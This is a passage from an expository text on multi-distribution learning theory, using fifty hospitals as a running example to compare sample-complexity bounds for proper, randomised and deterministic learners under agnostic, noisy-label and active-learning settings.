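A proper learner must return a single member of H. Zhang and colleagues construct a class, a loss function and k distributions for which any proper learner that succeeds with probability above 3/4 needs, on average, at least

dk / (240,000 ε²)

records, even if it samples adaptively. The theorem requires d to be at least 2 log(8k) and ε to be below 1/100. In the running example d is large enough, but ε is not small enough. Even with ε close to 0.01, the bound is only about 200 records, because the constant is so small. The result is about the growth rate, dk/ε².

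The hard instance has 2^d networks. One of them, h*, errs on half of the patients at every hospital. The others form k groups of equal size. Networks in group i also err on half of the patients at every hospital except hospital i, where they err slightly more often (on 52% of patients when ε is 0.005, for example). This excess is greater than ε, so h* is the only ε-optimal member of the class.

To find h*, the learner has to rule out every network in group 7. Only records from hospital 7 can help, because these networks are as good as h* elsewhere. Each record is like one coin toss per network, and the probability that a particular bad network still looks as good as h* after m records falls exponentially in mε². The group has about 2^d/k members, and the condition on d keeps the logarithm of that number at order d, so some members will look as good as h* by chance until m reaches order d/ε².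 The learner has to repeat this at every hospital, so it needs order dk/ε² records in total.

Other kinds of predictor solve this instance without any data. If the software draws one of the 2^d networks at random for each patient, the error is at most 50.04%, because only about one in fifty of the networks is worse than h* at any given hospital. A deterministic rule outside H can be perfect, because the construction makes the same answer correct for every patient and the rule can always give that answer. The lower bound thus comes from requiring the predictor to belong to H and does not cover other deterministic predictors.

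Learning each hospital separately already yields a member of H, and it matches the bound up to logarithmic factors.

The loss in the theorem of Zhang and colleagues ranges from −1 to 1, although on the records that occur it is only a rescaled count of mistakes. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, work with ordinary error rates and reach a similar conclusion from a different question. They ask how well a classifier trained at k hospitals can do at a rural hospital that supplied no data. They assume that H contains a hypothesis with an error of at most α at each of the k hospitals. Their algorithm estimates errors at every hospital and returns a member of H whose error is at most β at all of them, for some β above α. This takes about

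dk β / (β − α)²

records, up to logarithmic factors, and they prove that some classes require as many. Any member of H with an error of at most β at all k hospitals solves their problem. Their lower bound therefore carries over to proper multi-distribution learning, with α = OPT and β = OPT + ε. It holds when β is below 1/4 and d is at least 10 log k, so it covers the running example:

| | Proper learner | Other predictors |
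|---|---|---|
| OPT = 0 | 100,000 | 3,000 (majority vote) |
| OPT = 0.10 | 300,000 | 60,000 (randomised hypothesis) |

The first row shows that proper learning can cost a factor of about k even in the realizable case.

The number of records a single deterministic predictor needs also depends on the class. If every majority vote over members of H is itself in H, the learner can take the vote over π and still be proper. Dwork and colleagues note that about (d + k)/ε² records are then enough for a worst-case loss of 2·OPT + ε. The class of all functions on d points is closed under majority vote, but the class of linear classifiers is not, because a vote among several of them can have a boundary with corners.

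### Balanced colourings

The bound for proper learners does not apply to a deterministic predictor outside H, but finding such a predictor can take too much computing time. Larsen and colleagues show this with a reduction from discrepancy minimisation. The task in that problem is to give each column of an n × n table of zeros and ones one of two colours so that, in every row, the columns marked 1 split as evenly as possible between the colours. In 2011, Moses Charikar, Alantha Newman and Aleksandar Nikolov proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish tables with a perfectly even colouring from tables where every colouring leaves some row with an imbalance of at least c√n, for some constant c.

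In the reduction, each column becomes a scan and each row becomes two hospitals. The scans marked 1 in that row appear equally often among the patients at each hospital. Every patient at one hospital has the disease, and nobody at the other does. A deterministic predictor assigns a label to each scan, which is equivalent to colouring the columns. If it splits a row's scans evenly between the two labels, its error is 1/2 at both hospitals. If the row has m scans and one label outnumbers the other by s, its error is 1/2 + s/(2m) at one of the two hospitals.

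For example, with the rows {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4}, alternating labels give an error of 50% at all six hospitals. But with the rows {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}, two of the three scans must get the same label, so some hospital has an error of 100%. Flipping a fair coin for each patient gives an error of 50% at every hospital in both cases, so randomised predictors avoid the problem.

The class H shatters the n scans, so it contains every colouring. If the table has a perfectly even colouring, OPT is at most 1/2, and the learner must return a predictor whose error is at most 1/2 + ε at every hospital. If the table is of the other kind, every deterministic predictor has an error of at least 1/2 + c/(2√n) at some hospital, which is more than 1/2 + ε as long as n is below c²/(4ε²). Running the learner and computing the worst error of its output therefore answers the NP-hard question of which kind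 of table it is.

So no polynomial-time learner can always return an ε-optimal deterministic predictor that is fast to evaluate, unless NP is contained in BPP. BPP is the class of problems that randomised algorithms can solve in polynomial time with an error probability of at most 1/3. Most theorists expect BPP to equal P, so NP is very unlikely to be contained in it. Without the condition on evaluation time, the learner could return a program that stores the table and searches for a colouring only when a patient arrives.

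More data would not help, because the result holds even if the learner knows all k distributions exactly. ERM is also easy here, since H contains every labelling of the scans and the learner can choose the more common diagnosis for each one. The result therefore rules out every fast general method of combining ERM's outputs into a deterministic predictor, including the majority vote.

The hardness is asymptotic, however. With fifty hospitals, the table has at most 25 rows and columns, and a computer can quickly try all 34 million colourings. The hard instances also have an OPT of at least 1/2. To lower OPT, Larsen and colleagues add a common scan that has the same label at every hospital. The table in the proof can then have at most a constant times (OPT/ε)² rows. The argument therefore fails as OPT approaches zero, which is consistent with the fast voting algorithms for the realizable case.

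### Hospitals that agree about each scan

The reduction depends on pairs of hospitals that give the same scan opposite labels. Larsen and colleagues therefore also study label-consistent distributions, where a patient with a given scan has the same probability of disease at every hospital. The hospitals may still differ in how common each scan is, and H need not contain the best rule. Under label consistency, the researchers can turn any randomised hypothesis into a deterministic predictor with little extra data.

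The basic step is to draw a network from π separately for each scan and keep its answer for that scan permanently. If all scans are rare, the effects of these draws largely cancel within each hospital. If a scan is common, a single unlucky draw can affect many patients. In the fifty-hypothesis example, each hospital has only one scan, and each permanent answer is wrong with probability 2%. The chance that all fifty answers are right is 36%, and otherwise at least one hospital has an error of 100%.

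How much a wrong answer costs also depends on how clear the diagnosis is. Let D_i(x) be the share of hospital i's patients who have scan x, and let β_x be the probability of disease for that scan minus 1/2. Choosing the less likely diagnosis adds 2|β_x|D_i(x) to the hospital's error. Larsen and colleagues call a scan heavily biased if, at some hospital,

β_x² D_i(x) > ε² / (8 ln(4k/δ)).

For the running example with δ = 0.05, this gives the following thresholds:

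| Probability of the likelier diagnosis | Heavily biased if more common than |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.015% of a hospital's patients |
| 60% | 0.38% |
| 51% | 38% |

The algorithm has three steps:

1. Run a randomised learner with accuracy ε/2 to obtain π.
2. Draw about 1/ε² further records from each hospital, up to logarithmic factors. Wherever the records for a scan clearly favour one diagnosis, make that the permanent answer.
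3. For every other scan, draw a network from π and keep its answer.

With high probability, step 2 covers every heavily biased scan and always picks the likelier diagnosis. The diagnosis probabilities for a given scan are the same at every hospital, so this choice is the best one at all of them, and the predictor does at least as well as π on these scans. On the remaining scans, step 3 changes each hospital's error by at most about ε/2.

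A threshold of about ε² on β²D works for both steps. A scan with share D appears about D/ε² times among a hospital's new records, and the learner needs about 1/β² appearances to detect a bias of β, so it can detect the bias once β²D is above about ε². For the remaining scans, the variance that step 3 adds to a hospital's error is at most of order Σ β_x² D_i(x)². Since the shares sum to at most one, this sum is no larger than the largest β_x² D_i(x) among those scans. If that value is below about ε², the error typically changes by less than about ε. The logarithms in the exact threshold make both statements hold at all hospitals at once.

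A single deterministic predictor requires about k/ε² extra records, or 20,000 in the running example, for a total of 80,000. The theorem assumes a finite set of possible inputs, but the training time grows only with the logarithm of the size of that set.

Storing a permanent answer for every possible scan would take too much memory, so Larsen and colleagues compute the answers with a hash function, which turns each scan into a pseudo-random number. For fifty hospitals and δ = 0.05, a polynomial with about 17 random coefficients is enough for the hash, but it adds another logarithmic factor to the number of records needed. For scans outside step 2, the software predicts the disease if the share of π that predicts it is above a cut-off given by the hash. This cut-off varies from scan to scan, whereas a majority vote always uses 50%. The software has to run every network in π on each scan, while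 the randomised predictor needs only one network per patient.

*Agnostic Learning by Imitating* (2026) describes a related method for infinite input spaces. It divides the space into pieces of low probability and fixes one randomly drawn predictor on each piece. With high probability, this nearly preserves the average of any fixed, bounded test function.

Label consistency fails if hospitals follow different diagnostic guidelines, or if the scan leaves out something relevant that differs between their populations, such as age. But if the software has a record of which hospital a patient attends, the hospital's name can be part of the input. Label consistency then holds automatically, because no two hospitals share an input.

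Even without the name, step 3 works for rare scans, whether or not the hospitals agree about them. In the running example, it works if no scan accounts for more than 0.015% of any hospital's patients. Detailed medical images almost never repeat exactly, so the hardness result matters mainly for coarse inputs, such as short questionnaires. For detailed images, giving each scan a permanent answer only partly addresses the objection to coin tosses, because two scans that differ in one pixel can still get different diagnoses for no medical reason.

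### Groups within one population

Multi-group learning has a similar aim, but its groups are parts of a single population and may overlap, such as patients over 70 and patients of a particular clinic. The predictor has to compete with the best hypothesis for each group. For every group g and every h in H, it must satisfy

P(g) × [error of the predictor within g − error of h within g] ≤ ε,

where P(g) is the group's share of the population. Each scan has only one probability of disease in this population, so the groups cannot disagree about it.

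*Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) gives an algorithm that needs about (d_G + d_H)/ε² records, where d_G and d_H are the VC dimensions of the family of groups and of H. Okoroafor also proves a matching lower bound, up to logarithmic factors, for families that satisfy mild conditions. The algorithm calls ERM polynomially many times, each time optimising over a group and a hypothesis together. Its output is randomised, but can be made deterministic at the same rate if the inputs have a computable order, such as the lexicographic order for lists of numbers. Earlier deterministic methods for classes of finite VC dimension needed about 1/ε³ records.

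To remove the randomness, the learner sorts a fresh sample of inputs. The gaps between neighbouring inputs form cells of low probability, and the learner makes one random choice for each cell. Common inputs need separate treatment, as in the method of Larsen and colleagues. For each common input, the learner estimates which label has the lower expected loss and uses that label if the difference is clear.

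This does not yield a deterministic predictor for fifty hospitals from a small sample, because the factor P(g) makes the requirement weak for small groups. If the hospitals are equal parts of one population, an excess error of 0.05 at one of them counts as only 0.001. Okoroafor also gives a sample bound for the excess error within each group, which is about d_H/(γε²) for disjoint groups that each make up at least a share γ of the population. With γ = 1/50 this is 2,000,000 records, as many as learning each hospital separately would need. The benchmark is also stricter than OPT, since each hospital's error is measured against that of its own best hypothesis.

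### If computing time is free

Larsen and colleagues asked in 2024 how many records a learner needs to return a deterministic predictor outside H when the hospitals may disagree and computing time is unlimited. There appears to be no published answer as of early December 2026. For the running example, the answer lies between the general lower bound of 60,000 records and the 2,000,000 used by separate learning. Noarov and Roth write that randomised predictors can be statistically easier to learn in this setting, but the proved gap applies only to proper learners.

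Common scans that hospitals label differently are the difficult case. The learner has to choose answers for them that keep the error low at every hospital, and nobody has shown whether about (d + k)/ε² records contain enough information to do so.

Results differ between two related problems, both of which concern predicted probabilities in a single population. A predictor is calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the patients to whom it assigns a 30% risk have the disease. Multicalibration requires calibration within every group in a given family. Noarov and Roth prove that deterministic predictors achieve the optimal rate for multicalibration, about 1/ε³ when the number of groups is polynomial in 1/ε.

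Splitting inputs at a single threshold does not work there because, at the optimal sample size, inputs with probability between about ε³ and ε are too common for random rounding but too rare for accurate estimates. Noarov and Roth instead restrict the randomised prediction for each input to an interval that narrows as the number of records for that input grows. Fixing the prediction then adds less noise for more common inputs.

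In *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026) study a weaker requirement and do find a gap between randomised and deterministic predictors. The predictor must be calibrated over the whole population, but within each group its errors only have to average out to nearly zero, weighted by the group's size. When the number of groups is polynomial in 1/ε, the optimal number of records is about 1/ε^(5/2) for randomised predictors and 1/ε^(8/3) for deterministic ones, up to logarithmic factors. For ε = 0.05, that is about 1,800 compared with 2,900, ignoring constants and logarithms. The lower bound for deterministic predictors holds even with unlimited computing time.

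## Label noise and the loss of fast rates

Real hospitals may well fall between the realizable and the agnostic case. In that middle case, one rule gives the right diagnosis for every scan, but some records contain the wrong diagnosis because a test failed or somebody mistyped a code. A moderate rate of such mistakes barely increases the number of records a learner needs when there is one hospital, but Hanashiro and colleagues proved in 2026 that it can increase that number a lot when there are many.

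### One hospital with faulty records

Let h* be the rule that always gives the right diagnosis, and suppose that H contains it. Under random classification noise, each recorded label is wrong with the same probability η < 1/2. Massart noise, also called bounded label noise, lets this probability vary from scan to scan, up to a maximum of η. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) calls Massart noise the more realistic model because experts may find some cases harder to label than others.

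The loss still compares predictions with the recorded labels, so h* itself has an error of up to η, and no other predictor does better. If every label is wrong with probability exactly η, a hypothesis that misdiagnoses a share q of the patients has an error of

η + (1 − 2η)q.

As Diochnos explains, this kind of noise leaves the ranking of the hypotheses unchanged but shrinks the differences between their errors. With η = 1/4, h* has an error of 25%, and a network that misdiagnoses 10% of patients has an error of 30%.

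A learner can tell these two apart with few records by looking only at the patients on whom they disagree. For those patients, h* matches the record three times out of four. After fifteen such patients, h* matches most of the records with a probability of 98%, and finding fifteen takes about 150 records. Estimating a single error rate well enough to tell 25% from 30% with the same reliability takes about 1,400 records. Halving ε doubles the 150 and quadruples the 1,400.

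ERM benefits from this effect because it compares all networks on the same records. Up to logarithmic factors, it needs about

d / (ε(1 − 2η))

records under either kind of noise. For η = 1/4 this is 4,000 in the running example, compared with 2,000 without noise and 40,000 in the agnostic case. Massart and Nédélec (2006), in *Risk bounds for statistical learning*, proved that no method can do better by more than a logarithmic factor. Their bounds also show that the noise condition stops helping once 1 − 2η falls below about ε, where the rate becomes the agnostic d/ε².

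For a single distribution, theorists also understand the rates between fast and slow. In *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) study a weaker condition that allows some scans to have noise arbitrarily close to 1/2, provided they are rare. They prove that, for constant δ, the optimal number of samples is of order d/ε^(2−α), where α is between 0 and 1 and increases as very noisy scans become rarer.

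### Why testing becomes expensive

The fast rate might carry over to k distributions, because when ε is small, bounded noise rules out the almost evenly split scans used in the agnostic lower bounds. With η = 1/4, fifteen records of a scan are enough to identify its right diagnosis with 98% probability, however small ε is.

The training step of learn, test and drop still works with noisy labels. If h* is the same at all hospitals, every mixture of them satisfies the same noise bound, so ERM needs only about d/(ε(1 − 2η)) records per round. No network has lower error than h* at any hospital, so excess error is never negative, and by Markov's inequality each new network still works for at least half of the active hospitals.

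The testing step is where the fast rate is lost. The learner has to find out at which hospitals the new network works. Without noise, about 1/ε records are enough to check this. With η = 1/4, a good network errs on 25% of the records and a bad one on 30%. Hanashiro and colleagues show that a test for an error level of η needs on the order of

(ε + η) / ε²

records, up to logarithmic factors. This is about 1/ε if η is no larger than ε, and about 1/ε² if η is constant.

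The sample-efficient comparison from the one-hospital case cannot be used here, because it needs h*, or a network almost as good at that hospital, as a reference. Knowing that h* has an error of exactly 25% is not enough, because its observed error in a sample of n records typically differs from 25% by about 1/√n, and the learner cannot correct for this without h*. The learner could train a reference network on the hospital's own records, but that takes about d/ε records and amounts to learning the hospital separately.

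### What a learner can achieve

Hanashiro and colleagues work in the personalised setting. They assume that all hospitals share the same h* and that the learner knows an upper bound η_i on the noise at each one. They then consider three targets for the error at hospital i:

- the known bound η_i, plus ε
- OPT + ε, where OPT is now the largest error of h* at any hospital
- the actual error of h* at hospital i, plus ε.

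For the known bounds, learn, test and drop needs

d / (ε(1 − 2η)) + Σ (ε + η_i) / ε²

records up to logarithmic factors, where η is the largest of the η_i. The algorithm first compares this total with the cost of learning every hospital separately and uses the cheaper method. The table shows both terms for the running example when all hospitals have the same noise bound:

| Noise bound | Training | Testing | Total |
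|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1% | 2,000 | 1,200 | 3,200 |
| 5% | 2,200 | 2,000 | 4,200 |
| 25% | 4,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 |

A little noise does almost no harm at this accuracy. But at 25% noise, halving ε to 0.025 doubles the training term to 8,000 and raises the testing term to 22,000.

OPT is harder to use as a target because the learner does not know it, so in each round the learner tries the guesses 0, ε/2, ε, 3ε/2 and so on. For each guess, it drops the hospitals where the network's measured error is close to or below the guess, and it ends the round once half of the active hospitals are gone. This happens no later than the first guess that is at least OPT. That guess exceeds OPT by less than ε/2, and the test allows another ε/2, so every dropped hospital has an error of at most OPT + ε. With OPT = 0.25 and ε = 0.05, eleven guesses are enough.

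Higher guesses need larger samples, because an observed error rate near 25% fluctuates more than one near zero. The learner keeps the records from earlier guesses and only adds to them. Starting from zero saves records when the labels are cleaner than the known bound suggests. The total is of order

d / (ε(1 − 2η)) + k(ε + OPT) / ε²,

again up to logarithmic factors.

The tests need many samples because the target allows only ε on top of a noisy error rate. *Improved Algorithms for Collaborative PAC Learning* gives a method for a looser target, a worst-case loss of (2 + α)OPT + ε. For constant α, its sample bound is the same as in the realizable case. This target may be acceptable when OPT is 1%, but when OPT is 25% it allows an error above 50%, which is worse than random guessing.

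### Every learner pays for the tests

A different algorithm might avoid testing altogether. Hanashiro and colleagues prove that this would not help. Even if every label at every hospital is wrong with a known probability of exactly 1/4, a learner needs at least on the order of

d/ε + k · min{1/ε², d/ε}

records in the worst case. In the running example this expression is 2,000 + 50 × 400 = 22,000, against 3,000 without noise and 60,000 in the agnostic case. It exceeds the 10,000 in the table only because it leaves out constants, including the noise rate of 1/4. The d term keeps its fast rate, but each additional hospital costs about 1/ε² records, as in the agnostic case.

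The first term is the usual bound for one distribution. The proof of the second term starts from a problem the researchers call structured hypothesis testing. A tester receives a fixed network and must use one hospital's records to decide whether the network's error is at most 1/4 + ε/12 or at least 1/4 + ε. Either answer is acceptable if the error is between these values. The tester knows H and the noise rate but not h*.

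Suppose ε = 0.05, the hospital has 100 equally common scans, and the given network predicts "healthy" for all of them. Either none of the scans show the disease, or ten of them, chosen at random, do. The network's error is 25% in the first case and 30% in the second.

The tester can count positive records, whose share is also 25% or 30%, but detecting this difference takes about 1/ε² records. It can also look for individual scans with mostly positive records, but then it needs several records of the same scan. Checking one particular set of ten scans would be easier, but there are about 17 trillion such sets. Two random sets share only one scan on average, so evidence about one set is of little use for judging another. A calculation based on this overlap shows that the tester needs about 40 records to be right with probability 3/4 in both situations.

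In the general construction, a random d out of d² rare scans may show the disease. Each rare scan has probability 2ε/d, and a common healthy scan has the remaining probability. The test then takes order d/ε records, as long as d is at most 1/(2ε). The example above is the case d = 10, where the common scan has probability zero and d/ε is of the same order as 1/ε². For larger d, the proof reuses this instance, so the bound stops growing at 1/ε². Up to logarithms, the bound matches the better of the two available tests, measuring the error directly or training a reference network first.

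Now suppose each of the fifty hospitals has its own 100 scans, and at most one hospital has any diseased scans, and that hospital has exactly ten. H consists of the function that marks no scans as diseased and the functions that mark exactly ten, all at a single hospital. No function marks scans at two hospitals, so H cannot shatter a set with scans from more than one, and its VC dimension is still ten.

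The tester has to check every hospital, since any of them could have the diseased scans. If an algorithm usually drew only a few records from one hospital when all hospitals are healthy, we could simulate the other 49, as in Blum and colleagues' proof for the logarithmic overhead, and solve the one-hospital problem with fewer records than it requires. The expected number of records is therefore of order 1/ε² at every hospital, even if the algorithm samples adaptively.

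The last step turns any learner into a tester. We run the learner with the stricter accuracy ε/48, which gives each hospital a network almost as good as h*. This network can serve as the missing reference. Comparing it with the given network on the same fresh records takes only about 1/ε records per hospital. Testing all k hospitals therefore takes at most about k/ε more records than running the learner. Since the tests require order k · min{1/ε², d/ε} records, the learner must use nearly that many, even if it does no testing.

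This step also greatly affects the constants. After subtracting the term due to the comparison, the proof gives a useful bound only if d and 1/ε are both at least 40 million. The theorem therefore does not cover the running example, and the figure of 22,000 illustrates only how the bound grows.

The lower bound holds even for personalised learners, because the comparison uses only the network meant for each hospital. It therefore also holds for a single shared predictor, which could serve as all fifty networks. Hanashiro and colleagues leave open whether a learner can find a shared predictor with about d/ε + k/ε² records, and how the lower bound depends on the noise rate, which their proof fixes at 1/4.

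### When hospitals gain nothing by cooperating

If d is below 1/ε, the minimum in the lower bound is d/ε, and the bound becomes dk/ε. Learning each hospital separately needs the same number of records, up to logarithmic factors, so sharing data doesn't help substantially. With d = 10 and the running example's other values unchanged, separate learning takes 10,000 records, while learning and testing jointly takes 200 + 20,000. Without noise, joint learning would take 1,200.

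For larger d, sharing data still helps, but the saving cannot exceed a factor of about dε, however many hospitals take part, because separate learning needs d/ε samples per hospital and testing needs 1/ε². In the running example this factor is 5. Without noise, the saving approaches a factor of d = 100 as the number of hospitals grows.

The limit also depends on the target accuracy ε. If the hospitals in the running example want ε = 0.01 instead of 0.05, dε is 1 and joint learning loses its advantage. For any fixed class and constant noise, separate learning is the best strategy once ε is small enough. In the realizable and agnostic cases, by contrast, separate learning needs about dk/(d + k) times as many samples as joint learning for every ε.

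### Matching each hospital's own best error

The strictest of the three targets is the actual error of h* at each hospital, which the learner does not know. This is the excess objective, for which Hanashiro and colleagues proved the k√d/ε bound mentioned earlier. The bound comes from another testing problem, in which noise that varies between scans hides the difference the tester is looking for.

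Suppose that a hospital has d rare scans, which together account for a share ε of its patients. All other patients have one common scan. A given network again predicts "healthy" for everyone. Consider two possible situations:

- Every rare scan is healthy, but 46.5% of its records are positive by mistake.
- A random 62% of the rare scans show the disease, and 75% of their records are positive. The other rare scans are healthy and never have a positive record.

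In both situations, 46.5% of all records of rare scans are positive, and the noise stays below 49%. The network is optimal in the first situation, but in the second its error is about 0.31ε above that of h*.

The tester learns nothing from seeing each rare scan once, because a single record is equally likely to be positive in both situations. Two records of the same scan help, because they agree about 50% of the time if all rare scans are healthy and about 77% of the time otherwise. By the birthday paradox, the first repeat among d equally likely scans appears after about √d draws. Only a share ε of the records show a rare scan, so the test needs at least order √d/ε records. Placing this problem at one of k hospitals and turning the learner into a tester, as before, gives a lower bound of order k√d/ε records in total. The theorem applies only when d is at least 70 billion.

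The new term exceeds the k/ε² term for testing only if d is greater than 1/ε², which is 400 for ε = 0.05. With d = 10,000 and fifty hospitals, it adds 100,000 records to the 220,000 from the other terms, ignoring constants. The number of records needed may be even higher, since the best general upper bound is dk/ε, the same as for learning each distribution separately. This kind of instance cannot give a lower bound that matches it. A constant fraction of the instance's rare scans show the disease, so testing only requires a few scans to appear a fixed number of times each, which takes fewer than order d draws.

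The hidden difference depends on noise that varies between scans. If every label were wrong with a known probability of 1/4, more diseased scans would mean more positive records, so the two situations could not have the same share of positive records. Hanashiro and colleagues therefore describe their result as a statistical separation between random classification noise and Massart noise. With one distribution, ERM achieves the same rate under both. With k distributions, on the order of d/ε + k/ε² records are enough, up to logarithms, for constant noise at known rates. Matching the unknown best errors under Massart noise can take k√d/ε more. Because the noise varies and the target error is also unknown in the Massart case, this comparison does not show how many more records an unknown but constant noise rate would require.

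A similar gap was already known for computing time with one distribution, where reaching a known noise bound is easier than matching the unknown best error. According to *Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2022), about d log(1/ε)/((1 − 2η)²ε) samples are enough to reach OPT + ε under Massart noise, so data is not the obstacle. But Diakonikolas and Kane (2020) explain in *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* that the fastest known algorithms for linear classifiers guarantee only an error of η + ε, where η is the upper bound on the noise. They prove that efficient algorithms of a broad type, which use the data only through estimated averages, cannot get below an error of order η even when OPT is far smaller. For random classification noise, a polynomial-time algorithm has existed since 1994.

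## Fewer labels and easier instances

The sample complexities so far can overstate how many labels a learner needs. They count a scan and its diagnosis as one record, although a hospital may have thousands of stored scans and only the diagnoses take a doctor's time. They also hold for the hardest set of k distributions, and the fifty hospitals may be much easier to learn from.

### Asking only about disputed inputs

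In active learning, the learner can see any number of unlabelled inputs and chooses which ones to have labelled. Its label complexity is the number of labels it requests.

Suppose the results of a blood test are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each rule predicts the disease when the result is above some cut-off. If one of the rules is perfect, an ordinary learner needs about 1/ε labelled records to reach error ε, or 1,000 for ε = 0.001. An active learner can sort 1,000 unlabelled results and find the cut-off by binary search with about ten labels.

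Disagreement-based active learning extends this idea to inputs with no natural order. The learner keeps every hypothesis that could still be the best, and requests a label only if two of them make different predictions for the input. If the remaining cut-offs lie between 0.3 and 0.5, a result of 0.7 needs no label, because they all predict the disease.

The saving depends on how quickly the disputed region shrinks as the remaining hypotheses improve. Steve Hanneke introduced a measure of this in 2007, the disagreement coefficient. Consider all hypotheses that differ from the best one, h*, on at most a fraction r of inputs, and let P(r) be the probability of an input on which any two of them differ. The coefficient is

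θ(r₀) = sup P(r)/r, over all r ≥ r₀.

In the blood test example, a cut-off that differs from the true one on at most a fraction r of patients lies within r of it. The disputed region is therefore at most 2r wide, and θ is 2. In general, θ(r₀) can be as large as 1/r₀. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common scans, h* marks none of them as diseased, and for each scan there is one other hypothesis that marks only that scan. Each of these hypotheses differs from h* on only 0.1% of scans, but the disputed region contains every scan, so θ(0.001) is 1,000.

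In the realizable case, an ordinary learner needs about d/r labelled records to reach an error of r. Once the remaining hypotheses are within about r of h*, they disagree on only a fraction θr of new records, and an active learner requests labels only for those. Halving the error therefore takes about d/r × θr = dθ labels, however small r is. The total to reach error ε is of order dθ ln(1/ε), so active learning replaces the factor 1/ε with θ ln(1/ε).

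### Many hospitals with little noise

Rittler and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Agnostic Multi-Group Active Learning*, applied this approach to k distributions. Their bound for the realizable case is of order kdθ_max ln(1/ε), where θ_max is the largest disagreement coefficient at any hospital. In *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning*, Chicheng Zhang and Yihan Zhou reduced this to

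(d + k) θ_max ln(1/ε)

for any ε of at least 100 × OPT. For each halving of the error, their learner runs Blum and colleagues' algorithm on all the hospitals. When a record falls outside the disputed region, the learner fills in the label on which the remaining hypotheses agree. They also prove that, on some instances, a proper learner needs order kθ_max labels. Together with the known bound of order dθ for a single distribution, this leaves room to improve only the logarithm.

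With θ_max = 2, the running example takes about 900 labels instead of 3,000. But θ_max can easily be larger, as in the earlier class with 100 blood tests and a separate cut-off for each. Each test accounts for only 1% of patients, so a hypothesis with a total error of 5% may have the cut-off for any one test completely wrong. All results are therefore in dispute, θ(0.05) is 20, and this bound shows no saving from active learning.

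Binary search on each test would still need few labels. The star number s reflects this better than θ does. The star number is the size of the largest set of inputs in which, for each input, some hypothesis differs from h* on that input and on no other in the set. A single cut-off has s = 2, because it can move past the nearest result on either side, and 100 cut-offs have s = 200. Zhang and Zhou prove that on the order of s ln(1/ε) labels are enough if ε is at least 100(d + k) × OPT. For the 100 tests and ε = 0.0001, this is about 1,800 labels, while the bound with θ_max gives 276,000.

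The number of hospitals does not appear in this bound. In the realizable case, this is because the learner can pool all the hospitals and aim for an average error of ε/k, which adds only ln k to the logarithm. Pooling can fail for the bound with θ, because the pooled data can have a disagreement coefficient k times that of any single hospital. However, many classes have an infinite star number, including linear classifiers with two or more measurements.

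### Why noise requires labels everywhere

With a single distribution, the learner can ignore inputs on which all remaining hypotheses agree, even when labels are noisy. The hypotheses make the same errors on those inputs, so the errors do not affect which hypothesis is best. Rittler and Chaudhuri point out that this argument fails for the worst-case loss. An example from Zhang and Zhou, with numbers filled in, shows the problem.

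At hospital 1, network 1 makes no errors and network 2 errs on 20% of patients. At hospital 2, the networks disagree on 10% of patients, and network 2 is right about all of them. They also share some errors there, among the patients on whom they agree:

| Shared errors at hospital 2 | Worst-case loss of network 1 | Worst-case loss of network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of patients | 15% | 20% |
| 15% of patients | 25% | 20% |

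The learner cannot choose the better network without labels for undisputed scans. It can use one estimate of the shared errors at each hospital for all the remaining hypotheses, so the number of labels needed for this estimate does not depend on d. Estimating an error rate of about OPT to within ε takes on the order of OPT/ε² labels, as in the tests that Hanashiro and colleagues analysed for noisy labels.

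Zhang and Zhou's algorithm for noisy labels first runs the low-noise method down to an error of 100 × OPT. It then labels a sample of undisputed scans at each hospital and stores it. Finally, it runs the Hedge-based algorithm of Zhang and colleagues, requesting a new label only for disputed scans and reusing the stored sample for the rest. Up to logarithmic factors, the total is

θ_max (d + k)(1 + OPT²/ε²) + k · OPT/ε².

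The next table compares the bounds, without logarithms, for the running example with OPT = 0.10 and θ_max = 2. The first row is Zhang and Zhou's bound for ordinary sampling, from the same paper.

| Method | Order of the number of labels | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Label every record | (d + k)(OPT + ε)/ε² | 9,000 |
| Rittler and Chaudhuri | kdθ_max²(1 + OPT²/ε²) + k/ε² | 120,000 |
| Zhang and Zhou | θ_max(d + k)(1 + OPT²/ε²) + k · OPT/ε² | 3,500 |

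The term k · OPT/ε² grows with the number of hospitals and the noise. When OPT is well above ε, this term limits the bound's improvement over labelling every record to a factor of about 1 + d/k. This factor is 3 in the running example, and close to 1 when the number of hospitals is much larger than d.

Zhang and Zhou prove that proper learners cannot avoid this term when OPT is at least 8ε. Their hard instance has two networks. For OPT = 0.40 and ε = 0.05, the errors are:

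| | Hospital 1 | Ordinary hospital | Odd hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0% | 30% | 50% |
| Network 2 | 40% | 10% | 30% |
| Fair coin between them | 20% | 20% | 40% |

Only network 1 is ε-optimal if the other 49 hospitals are all ordinary, and only network 2 is ε-optimal if one of them is odd. An odd hospital differs from an ordinary one only in the errors that both networks share. A learner that must choose one network therefore has to check, at every hospital, scans on which the two networks agree.

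The last row shows why the proof does not cover randomised predictors. Tossing a coin for each patient is ε-optimal in both situations and requires no labels. Zhang and Zhou describe their algorithms as proper, but the one for noisy labels ends with Hedge and returns a randomised hypothesis, so the lower bound does not apply to it either. They conjecture that the term is also unavoidable for improper learners, but leave this open.

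The algorithm needs to know OPT in advance. It must also track all the remaining hypotheses, and Zhang and Zhou give no efficient method for doing so. It can also be hard to tell whether θ_max is small. Decision trees are among the most common classifiers, but *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) contains the first analysis of their disagreement coefficient.

### When one hospital is clearly the hardest

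The worst-case lower bounds come from instances in which the learner has to detect differences of about ε at many hospitals. Larger differences are easier to detect. Suppose the best achievable loss is 0.40 at hospital 1 and 0.05 at hospital 2, and the learner has two networks to choose from:

| | Loss at hospital 1 | Loss at hospital 2 | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
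| Network B | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

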